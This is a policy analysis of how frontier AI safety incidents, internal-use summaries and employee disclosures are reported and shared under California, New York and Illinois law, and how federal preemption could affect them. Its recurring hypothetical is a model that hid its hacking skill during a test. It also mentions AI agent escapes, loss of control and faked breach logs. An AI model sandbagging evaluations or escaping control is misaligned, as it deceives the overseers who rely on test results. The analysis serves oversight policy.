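Suppose a developer reports that a frontier model hid its skill at breaking into software. In five sentences, the developer says that the model found few flaws in a March test and many in a May test, and that it appears from the logs to have held back in March.

If the company named the affected programs, a cybersecurity analyst at Cal OES could immediately find out which public agencies used them and help those agencies patch the programs or block attacks. Snow's centre does this kind of work every day. An emergency agency is a good recipient for a report about an attack that is under way or likely.

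It is harder to tell whether the model really hid its ability. The testers in March might have missed a skill that the model never concealed, because they gave it poor instructions or too few attempts. To find out, someone with experience in evaluating AI models would have to read the records of the March test and repeat it under better conditions. Neither state's law requires the company to include those records in an incident report.

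Snow testified that the internal-use summaries would help the centre identify risk patterns that attackers might exploit, which suggests that his agency may read them with attackers in mind. That focus is natural for people whose job is to stop attackers, but the summaries cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, where there may be no attacker. Snow plainly understood the distinction, because he stressed in the same testimony that no human had directed the summer's breaches. It is unclear whether his staff have the training to act on it.

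A developer can send its 24-hour notice of imminent danger to the police instead of the state's emergency office, so the office could be among the last to learn of the most urgent cases.

DFS is a financial regulator with different habits. Its staff read confidential filings, examine companies' internal controls and check whether a firm has followed its own written policies. Those skills suit frontier AI frameworks well. For example, a bank examiner would be familiar with disputes like the one over the wording of OpenAI's safety policy. Gilman has a similar background as the former general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company. DFS has also begun to treat frontier AI as a risk to the firms it supervises. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that DFS urged banks and insurers to consider powerful new models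 when they update their cyber-risk assessments.

A compliance specialist could still miss the importance of a test result, because a jump from eight successful break-ins to 70 violates no policy if the company's framework did not address it. New York's new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the DFS office review companies' frameworks. It could give the office the technical readers it lacks, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to let the centre test an unreleased model.

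Choosing a financial regulator also gives New York access to the systems these regulators already use to exchange confidential records. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using one of these systems to share AI safety reports between states.

Neither state office looks as well equipped as CAISI to assess how capable a new model is and what it might do next, although CAISI cannot require companies to report.

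### Are developers complying?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, expressed the clearest public doubt. At the 10 August hearing, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She had just said it was no secret that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, so she may have doubted that the law covered anyone, as well as whether covered companies were obeying it.

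OpenAI published a framework in May to meet the act, and Anthropic maintains one as well. Publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it, but both companies accept that the duties apply to them, since they would otherwise have had little reason to publish one.

Snow testified that Cal OES "can receive" confidential quarterly summaries, but did not say that any had arrived. A developer that reported at the end of each calendar quarter, and had an assessment to summarise each time, would have owed two summaries by the date of the hearing, so five such developers would have owed ten. Cal OES could probably have given the total received without revealing anything sensitive about a particular company. It gave no total, so it may have received none.

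Snow said that after the summer's incidents, the centre had briefed developers on their reporting obligations under SB 53 and scheduled more meetings. The agency deserves credit for acting quickly, but the companies would have needed less explanation if filings had become routine in the law's first seven months. Bauer-Kahan concluded that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful to the state than what it would get under SB 53.

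On 27 October, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee held a hearing to review SB 53's outcomes. Lawmakers questioned company executives and experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, PBS KVIE). Bauer-Kahan said it was not acceptable to let models loose and then accept the consequences, and she promised a comprehensive package of bills once the Legislature returned. Lawmakers also asked the companies to help write the new rules.

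The hearing is good evidence that the legislature that passed SB 53 considers it insufficient. It is weaker evidence about compliance, because a company can lose control of an agent without violating SB 53, and can follow every reporting rule and still have nothing to file. The hearing is not known to have produced a total for incident reports or summaries.

### The first annual reports

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 escapes, so a report of no incidents would show that the law covered few of the year's events, or that few companies thought it covered them. The report does not have to say how many internal-use summaries arrived, so the doubt about those may continue. The Department of Technology's first yearly advice on the law's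 definitions is due by the same date.

New York's first report is due in January 2028. It will combine and anonymise information about incidents and may recommend changes to the act, but it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the law covers so few developers, even a short description of an incident may identify the company. Anyone relying on the report could learn of a January 2027 incident a year late.

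## Who else may see the reports, including federal officials?

All three states with frontier AI laws may share incident reports with the federal government, but none has to. From January 2027, New York may also share internal-use summaries, the filings most likely to describe an unreleased model. The sharing clauses in the California and Illinois laws don't cover these summaries. There is no publicly known agreement for California to send its reports to a federal agency, and no publicly known case in which it has sent one.

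### What California keeps from the public

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask to see state records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from covered employees (staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents). The state constitution protects public access to official records, so the Legislature had to justify the exemption. It said these documents might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

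The exemption covers the whole document, so Cal OES doesn't have to release a version without the dangerous details. It also has no end date, so a report about a software flaw would remain exempt years after everyone had fixed it.

For internal-use summaries, Cal OES must also take all necessary precautions to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. The reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, applies this limit to "any reports related to internal use". That might include an incident report about a model that only the developer's employees had used.

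The yearly report that Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027 will reveal little of this. It covers only incidents, doesn't name companies, and goes to the Legislature and the Governor. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, that would harm public safety or national security, or that other laws forbid it to disclose. If a developer had reported a model that hid its skill at breaking into software, Cal OES could probably write that it had reviewed one case of deception, but it would probably have to omit the names of the vulnerable programs, which a federal cyber analyst would most want to know.

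The attorney general must write a similar yearly report on disclosures by covered employees. It has the same exclusions and must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

### What California may send to Washington

Under SB 53, the attorney general or Cal OES "may transmit" incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but there is no deadline. Cal OES doesn't have to tell federal officials that a report exists, so they may not know to ask for it. If they do ask, the act lets Cal OES refuse.

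When the state sends a report, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The act does not require it to consider the danger of keeping a warning within the state. National security could be a reason to share a report or to withhold it. For example, a report that a model can break into power companies' networks would be risky to circulate, but it could be riskier to withhold from the officials who help those companies defend themselves.

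The clause does not mention internal-use summaries. The omission looks deliberate, because the next subdivision, on public records, lists summaries alongside incident reports and employee reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's guide, likewise describes the sharing power as covering incident reports. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the summaries replaced published risk assessments. Lawmakers may have seen limited sharing as part of that compromise.

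A cautious official at Cal OES would probably not share a summary, because SB 53 permits the state to send the other two kinds of document, which implies that it may not send this one. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the act doesn't expressly forbid sharing a summary and courts must read the act liberally to serve its purposes. A federal expert might also count as one of the "personnel" with a need to know, since the act doesn't define the word, but the need-to-know rule restricts access and doesn't authorize anyone to send anything.

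Cal OES could avoid the problem by asking the developer to send a copy to CAISI, because SB 53 doesn't restrict what a company does with its own summary. An official might also warn a federal agency of the danger without sending the document, but the act doesn't make clear whether repeating a summary's contents would break the need-to-know rule.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the DFS office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". That phrase plainly covers the federal government without naming it.

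The office also has more freedom to share than its Californian counterpart. The law suggests reasons for sending a report, such as the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The office may consider risks to trade secrets and security but doesn't have to. It must consider sending reports to New York's attorney general but to no one else, so a decision to send one to federal officials will depend on whether an official in the office thinks of it.

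Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is closer to California's law. Developers must send incident reports to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The agency also receives the internal-use summaries. Either office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the clause doesn't cover the summaries or the covered employees' reports, so it is the narrowest of the three.

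| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| May send incident reports to federal officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May send internal-use summaries | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| May send covered employees' reports | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Risks of sharing | Must strongly consider them | May consider them | Must strongly consider them |
| Who in the state may read the summaries | Personnel with a specific need to know | Personnel authorised to know | Personnel with a specific need to know |
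| First yearly report on incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from January 2028 | Due by 1 January 2029 |

The difference could matter as early as next summer. Suppose a developer's staff conclude in May 2027 that an unreleased model might attack outside systems while employees are using it, and the developer sends a summary to California and New York on 30 June. New York could forward it to CAISI the same day, but California's law has no clause that clearly allows the state to do so. Because the same few companies will owe summaries to both states, New York could give CAISI much of what California doesn't share, provided the model has enough connection to New York for that state's law to cover it.

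Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of what they learn about internal use. They expect the federal government to take the lead when a model threatens national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. They think assessments of internal use and unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They also point out that a company has already borne most of the burden by the time it files a summary, so a state that restricts sharing of the document gives up most of the benefit.

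This criticism applies to California and Illinois but not to New York. It is convincing if the summaries are informative. But if a developer leaves out the model's name and test scores, as California's law permits, federal officials would learn little from a forwarded summary except whom to contact.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted copy of each report from the annual audits that begin in 2028, so federal officials can read it without requesting access. The sharing clause doesn't cover the full version, which is exempt from Illinois's Freedom of Information Act if the state obtains it.

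### Which federal agency would receive a report?

None of the three laws names a federal recipient, but CAISI, CISA and the FBI are plausible ones. CAISI has the expertise to judge what a model can do, CISA helps defend computer networks, and the FBI investigates crimes. If a developer reported that its model had hidden its hacking skill, CAISI could try to repeat the test and CISA could warn the operators of vulnerable software. The FBI would have a clearer role if someone had used the model in an attack. A state official might therefore need to send the same report to two agencies, and would have to know enough about the model to choose them.

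California's existing federal contacts are mainly with security agencies. In August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES named CISA and the FBI among the federal partners, but not CAISI. The head of Cal OES, Caroline Thomas Jacobs, is also California's homeland security advisor (Governor of California, 2026), which should give her ready access to the Department of Homeland Security. A report of an attack in progress could therefore reach a suitable federal agency fairly easily, but a report about a new capability might go to officials poorly placed to assess it.

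The state has other networks for sharing cyber threat information, but they serve different purposes. In August the governor's office announced a programme to help state agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure operators detect attacks. On its SB 53 web page, Cal OES also offers California public bodies free membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a cybersecurity network. Nothing on the page suggests that AI reports will be shared through this network. A network with so many members would suit a general warning about a software flaw better than a confidential report on an unreleased model.

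A limited search of public sources found no standing agreement between California and a federal agency on SB 53 reports, and no record that any reports had been shared. An unpublished agreement may exist, or Cal OES may have shared something informally. But California's cybersecurity centre was still writing its procedures in August, so there was probably no settled process for sharing reports then. Cal OES has also never confirmed that it received a report, so it may have had nothing to share. New York's office can't have shared any mandatory reports yet, because developers don't have to file them until January.

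Politics could also affect how officials use this discretion. When Governor Newsom published new AI recommendations in November, he accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State officials would need to trust the federal government with sensitive documents while their political leaders are in open conflict with it. State and federal cybersecurity staff seem to work together despite this, and a written agreement would make that cooperation less dependent on who holds office.

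Only the 24-hour notice of imminent danger avoids the state's discretion, because a developer may be able to send it straight to the FBI.

### Would a report stay confidential in federal hands?

The states' exemptions apply only to requests under their own public records laws. New York's exemption covers even a report that the DFS office has sent to another government body. But if CISA or CAISI held a copy, someone could request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act, and the agency would need a federal ground for refusing.

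A federal agency that received a report would often have legal grounds to withhold it from someone who requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts properly classified information, confidential commercial information and some law enforcement records, and a description of a model's weaknesses could well fall under at least one of these exemptions. But the agency would have to decide which parts of the report qualified, and the requester could challenge that decision in court. A state official therefore can't promise a developer in advance that the whole report will stay secret.

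The revoked federal duty offered stronger protection, because the Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to publish companies' confidential answers. A report that a state voluntarily shares doesn't automatically get that protection. A sharing agreement could require the federal agency to mark the report as confidential and consult the state before releasing any of it, but it couldn't create a new exemption from disclosure under federal law. Until someone settles these terms, California's duty to consider trade secrets gives Cal OES a defensible reason not to share a report.

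### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A company has good reason to write less if it expects the public to read its report. It might describe an attack method in general terms or leave out a weakness it hasn't fixed. Arnold and Llerena, who want much more sharing, agree that companies need clear rules on confidentiality. The case for keeping raw incident reports from the public is strong while a danger persists but weakens once the company has dealt with it.

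That argument only partly applies to federal officials, who can read a report without publishing it. But companies have a separate reason to worry about them, as Anthropic's forced suspension of two models in June showed. A developer may word its summary more carefully, and include less detail, if it expects the Commerce Department to read it as well as Cal OES. Even so, federal evaluators would learn more from a somewhat less detailed summary than from a candid one that only Cal OES can read.

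Keeping reports from outside experts also deprives officials of their help. After the Hugging Face breach became public, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors examined the published facts and asked questions that Arnold and Llerena consider invaluable. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, none of these people could have helped officials understand the breach.

A flaw that a model finds in one company's software may exist in many other companies' software, so those companies may need a warning too. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to alert them. California's transmission clause names only public bodies, so it does not expressly allow Cal OES to send a report to a software maker. The agency could presumably still warn the company about the flaw without sending the report. A related bill, AB 979, passed the Assembly by 78 votes to none. It would require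 the state's cybersecurity centre to write a playbook for sharing information across the AI community, according to the California Legislature's 2025 analysis.

Foreign governments face similar limits. California's list of recipients doesn't include them, so Cal OES has no clear authority to send an incident report to Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute has more experience testing frontier models than any state office. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" might be broad enough to include the institute. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the European Union's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. With such an agreement, the US federal government could learn from European authorities about a risk inside a Californian company that Cal OES already knew about but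 had no clear power to pass on.

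## What can employees disclose, and to whom?

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who warn a federal agency directly, even when their company has nothing to report to California. This could be the law's most direct way for the federal government to learn about an unreleased model. But few employees qualify, the danger they report must be enormous, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone who receives the warning to investigate it. No such disclosure in 2026 is publicly known. The employee warnings that drew lawmakers' attention that year were public statements, which SB 53 doesn't protect.

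### Who may report, and about what

The protections in California's Labor Code apply to a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for hacking skill almost certainly qualifies, but a researcher who works on training methods and notices an alarming result on a colleague's screen probably doesn't. The definition doesn't specify whether safety must be a main part of the person's job.

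A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on reporting and transparency.

Neither ground requires an incident. The conditions about death and injury are part of the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who counts as a covered employee but doesn't limit what that employee may report. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) misreads the text in concluding that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. When the outlet asked Senator Wiener whether the law protected people who spoke up before any harm, he answered that he thought it would be "before or after".

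The outlet's criticism of how large the danger must be is stronger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, told the outlet that an employee would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, so she overstates the difficulty. Still, an employee who feared that a model might kill ten people could not rely on the first ground, because ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk.

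The first ground requires the employee to fear for public health or safety, so even a danger of a billion dollars in damage might not qualify. A cyberattack that only emptied bank accounts could fall outside this ground, whereas one that shut down hospitals would fit it.

In another respect, the protection is wider than the duty to report incidents, because the Labor Code covers catastrophic risk from any general-purpose model, including one below the 10²⁶ threshold. An employee can therefore report such a risk from a half-trained model or a smaller model like the one involved in Anthropic's breaches.

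Disclosures on the second ground could expose gaps in the companies' filings. If a developer skips a risk assessment that it promised in its framework, state officials are unlikely to notice, but the person assigned to do it would know. An OpenAI safety engineer who saw the faked logs from the Hugging Face breach, and reasonably believed that the company owed California a report, could have told a federal agency without waiting for OpenAI's lawyers to agree.

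### Who may receive the information

SB 53 protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

- the California attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee, such as a manager;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority." CAISI and the FBI would surely count, but it's less certain that a member of Congress would. Naming federal recipients improved on the vetoed SB 1047. Under that bill, employees could have reported noncompliance to the state's Labor Commissioner or attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

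The list does not include Cal OES, which receives the companies' incident reports, or journalists, outside researchers and the public. A covered employee who knows of a lawful but dangerous project should therefore contact the attorney general or a federal agency rather than Cal OES.

Employees may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The Assembly committee explained that the attorney general must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. This referral requirement is the closest thing to a duty to act, but it doesn't guarantee an investigation, and when no law has been broken it may be unclear which authority is appropriate. An employee who contacts CAISI directly isn't guaranteed even a referral, since a California statute can't control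 how a federal agency handles the reports it receives.

### A sudden gain that breaks no law

Suppose the engineer who tested the half-trained model in March and May in the earlier example works in San Francisco. The model became much better at breaking into programs between the two tests, but the company doesn't have to report this as an incident. She believes the model could now attack hospital networks on its own, and she knows the company plans to let it work on internal systems with an open internet connection.

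She is probably a covered employee, because her job is to look for dangerous abilities. The plan to connect the model to the internet links the danger to the company's own activities, and a failure of many hospitals could plausibly kill more than 50 people. She doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a law. If her belief is reasonable, she can give CAISI both test results that afternoon, while the company's next internal-use summary might reach Cal OES weeks later without any scores.

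The engineer would have a much weaker case that the company's activities posed a substantial danger if the company had isolated the model and tightened its security as soon as it saw the result. The model would be just as capable, and federal officials would have the same reason to want to know about it. But SB 53 protects reports of danger, so an employee who only wants officials to know about a new capability takes a risk.

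A colleague who sees the same scores but has no responsibility for safety has even less protection. He would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53. In this example the company hasn't violated SB 53, so section 1102.5 wouldn't protect him. It's also unclear whether SB 53 would protect the engineer herself if she worked at the data centre in Texas, because the company could argue that California's employment rules don't apply there.

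If the engineer writes to CAISI, its staff can ask the company about the model, but the company can refuse to answer. BIS could have compelled answers under the Defense Production Act. Officials would learn about the jump early from her email and might get good evidence, but they would gain no new power to follow it up.

### The internal channel

A large frontier developer must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a danger or a violation, an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. The statute imposes this duty only on large frontier developers, although National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert, lists it as a duty of all frontier developers.

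The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. If the engineer reported her concern on 20 May, she should have an update by about 20 June. The directors would learn of it by 30 June if the company reports to them by calendar quarter.

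None of this goes to a government office. The channel may get a danger fixed, which matters more than who hears about it, but the federal government learns nothing directly from it. The channel also leaves a record that directors knew about a problem, and investigators could later request that record. Alabama's attorney general, for example, has already sought OpenAI's records of staff who raised concerns.

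### Retaliation and secrecy agreements

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure, and it must remind covered employees of their rights through workplace notices or a yearly written notice. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she was dismissed, for example, she must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

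She can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, such as one that lets her keep her job. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she denies the misconduct it alleged. The commentary points out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove, but it probably wouldn't have helped her, because her reported concerns were not about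 a catastrophic risk.

Secrecy agreements have been the other obstacle. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter complaining about broad confidentiality agreements and about whistleblower laws that didn't cover the risks they feared, because those risks were not yet illegal.

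SB 53 partly addresses that complaint by barring developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't lawfully stop the engineer from writing to CAISI, but it can still stop her from talking to a newspaper. As San Francisco Public Press noted, the act doesn't address companies taking back an employee's shares. Doing so because of a protected disclosure would look like retaliation, however. The act also doesn't specify whether "employee" includes former employees.

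Federal contracts and federal trade secret law could weaken the protection further. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer, so secrecy terms in a defence contract might override it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret confidentially to officials, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reported a danger that involved no suspected violation would have to rely on SB 53 if the company accused her of disclosing its secrets.

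### The people left out

Early drafts of SB 53's whistleblower protections covered every employee, contractor, board member and corporate officer. San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers narrowed the definition in amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Wiener's office would not tell the outlet who had asked for the changes. California's expert working group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

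The exclusion affects well-informed people, including the outside testers developers hire to look for dangerous abilities. An outside partner left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet before the breaches disclosed in July. SB 53's whistleblower provisions wouldn't protect that partner's staff if they warned CAISI about the tests.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them might misuse it, and that the companies had legitimate trade secrets. That is a good argument against protecting disclosures to the public, but it is weaker here because SB 53 protects only reports to officials or inside the company. Federal and state officials already handle trade secrets, and a false alarm from a contractor would take some of their time.

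Wiener has called it a bold step to protect reports about practices that may not be illegal. San Francisco Public Press replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports, and cover contractors too.

### New York and Illinois

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk noted. The bill introduced in March 2025 would have protected employees, including contractors, who told the developer or the attorney general about a serious risk of critical harm, even if the developer had complied with the law. Lawmakers removed these protections before passing the bill that June.

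New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, fills much of the gap. It protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people. The law covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports to federal agencies and Congress. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger.

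This section protects an engineer in New York better than SB 53 protects one in San Francisco. But it applies to people who work in New York, so it probably won't help the many frontier AI staff who work in California.

Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has protected employees who tell a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state's frontier AI law has no clause for passing such reports to federal officials, so an employee who wants those officials to know would do better to contact them directly.

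| Law | Who can use it | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk |
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | No |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees generally | Yes, if substantial and specific |

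All four laws protect reports to federal agencies.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers across the country the same protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. His office argued in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures to the federal government, including Congress.

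The federal bill, S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The provision on security lapses would help because a developer need not report the theft of model weights to California as an incident unless someone is hurt. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own supervisor among those to whom workers could safely report, and reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies.

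Under the federal bill, the San Francisco engineer's colleague, whom SB 53 leaves out, could make a protected report if the company ignored the danger. If the company responded well, neither the engineer nor the colleague would have an obvious failure to report. The bill would therefore protect more people than SB 53 does, but it also wouldn't clearly protect someone who reported only that a model had become more capable.

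The bill has gained support but has not advanced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that twenty-two groups had endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. That committee had taken no recorded action by June 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

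### Warnings from employees in 2026

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote in a public thread on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

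SB 53 did not protect either man's posts, because the public isn't one of the law's listed recipients. As reported, the posts also made a forecast and criticized the industry, rather than disclosing test results or a specific danger from a particular model. Either man may have told officials more in private, and SB 53 might have protected that.

The posts drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff, including from lawmakers who seldom join the debate, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. But they gave federal officials little to check. On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A confidential report with test records would have been harder to dismiss, though far fewer people would have known about it.

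Protected disclosures are confidential, so the lack of a public example doesn't prove that nobody has made one. The first evidence is due in a yearly report that the California attorney general must publish for the Legislature and the Governor, starting on 1 January 2027. The report will contain combined and anonymised information about the employee reports that the office has reviewed, so it won't cover disclosures that employees made only to CAISI.

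## Could federal law shut the state channels down?

Congress could end the state reporting duties with a single law, but had not passed one by the start of December 2026. The president cannot end them by executive order. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports on more kinds of incidents than either state does and send them directly to the Commerce Department. As introduced in July, it could also have stopped the state duties months before the federal ones began. Its Democratic co-author is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

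### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a state law gives way where the two clash. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes three forms:

- In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject.
- In conflict preemption, a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress set out to achieve.
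- In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for the states, even if the statute doesn't mention them.

An express preemption clause can set a ceiling, which displaces stricter state laws, or a floor, which sets a national minimum and lets stricter state laws stand.

None of this clearly affects SB 53 or the RAISE Act today. Congress has not barred states from regulating in this area, and no general federal reporting duty exists that the state laws could conflict with. A narrow conflict is possible. For example, if federal agencies classified a developer's score on their cyber benchmark, the developer could not lawfully include that score in a report to Cal OES, though it could still report the incident.

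Some supporters of preemption think Congress could displace state laws without saying so. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argued that a Senate bill on voluntary best practices would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That argument seems weak, because courts usually infer field preemption from extensive binding rules, and voluntary practices would leave states ample room to impose their own requirements.

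An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. It can direct federal lawyers to go to court or agencies to withhold money, but it cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days of the president's order on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is on the other side of the debate, agreed at a Washington Legal Foundation event that preemption authority ultimately rests with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a binding regulation, but only by using power that Congress has given it.

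### Federal attempts since 2025

The first attempt, which would have gone furthest, was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans put into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later.

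That November, President Trump asked Republicans to pass a ban, either separately or as part of the annual defence bill, which many lawmakers treat as must-pass. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that the House majority leader said his party was considering it. This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

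Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reported that a state whose AI rules count as "onerous" also loses access to federal BEAD broadband grants that do not go towards building networks. A state might decide that a law isn't worth the lost grants, but the law stays in force until the state's legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. New York still adopted the final text of the RAISE Act in March 2026.

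In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop a bill resembling SB 53. HB 286, proposed by Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers above the same computing threshold, put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, and required them to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back. The White House had no legal power over Utah's legislature, and such a letter would carry much less weight in California or New York, where Democrats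 are in charge.

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. The framework would still let states enforce general child-protection laws. It is not legally binding, but it shows that the administration objects to laws like SB 53, which regulates development by requiring reports on unreleased models.

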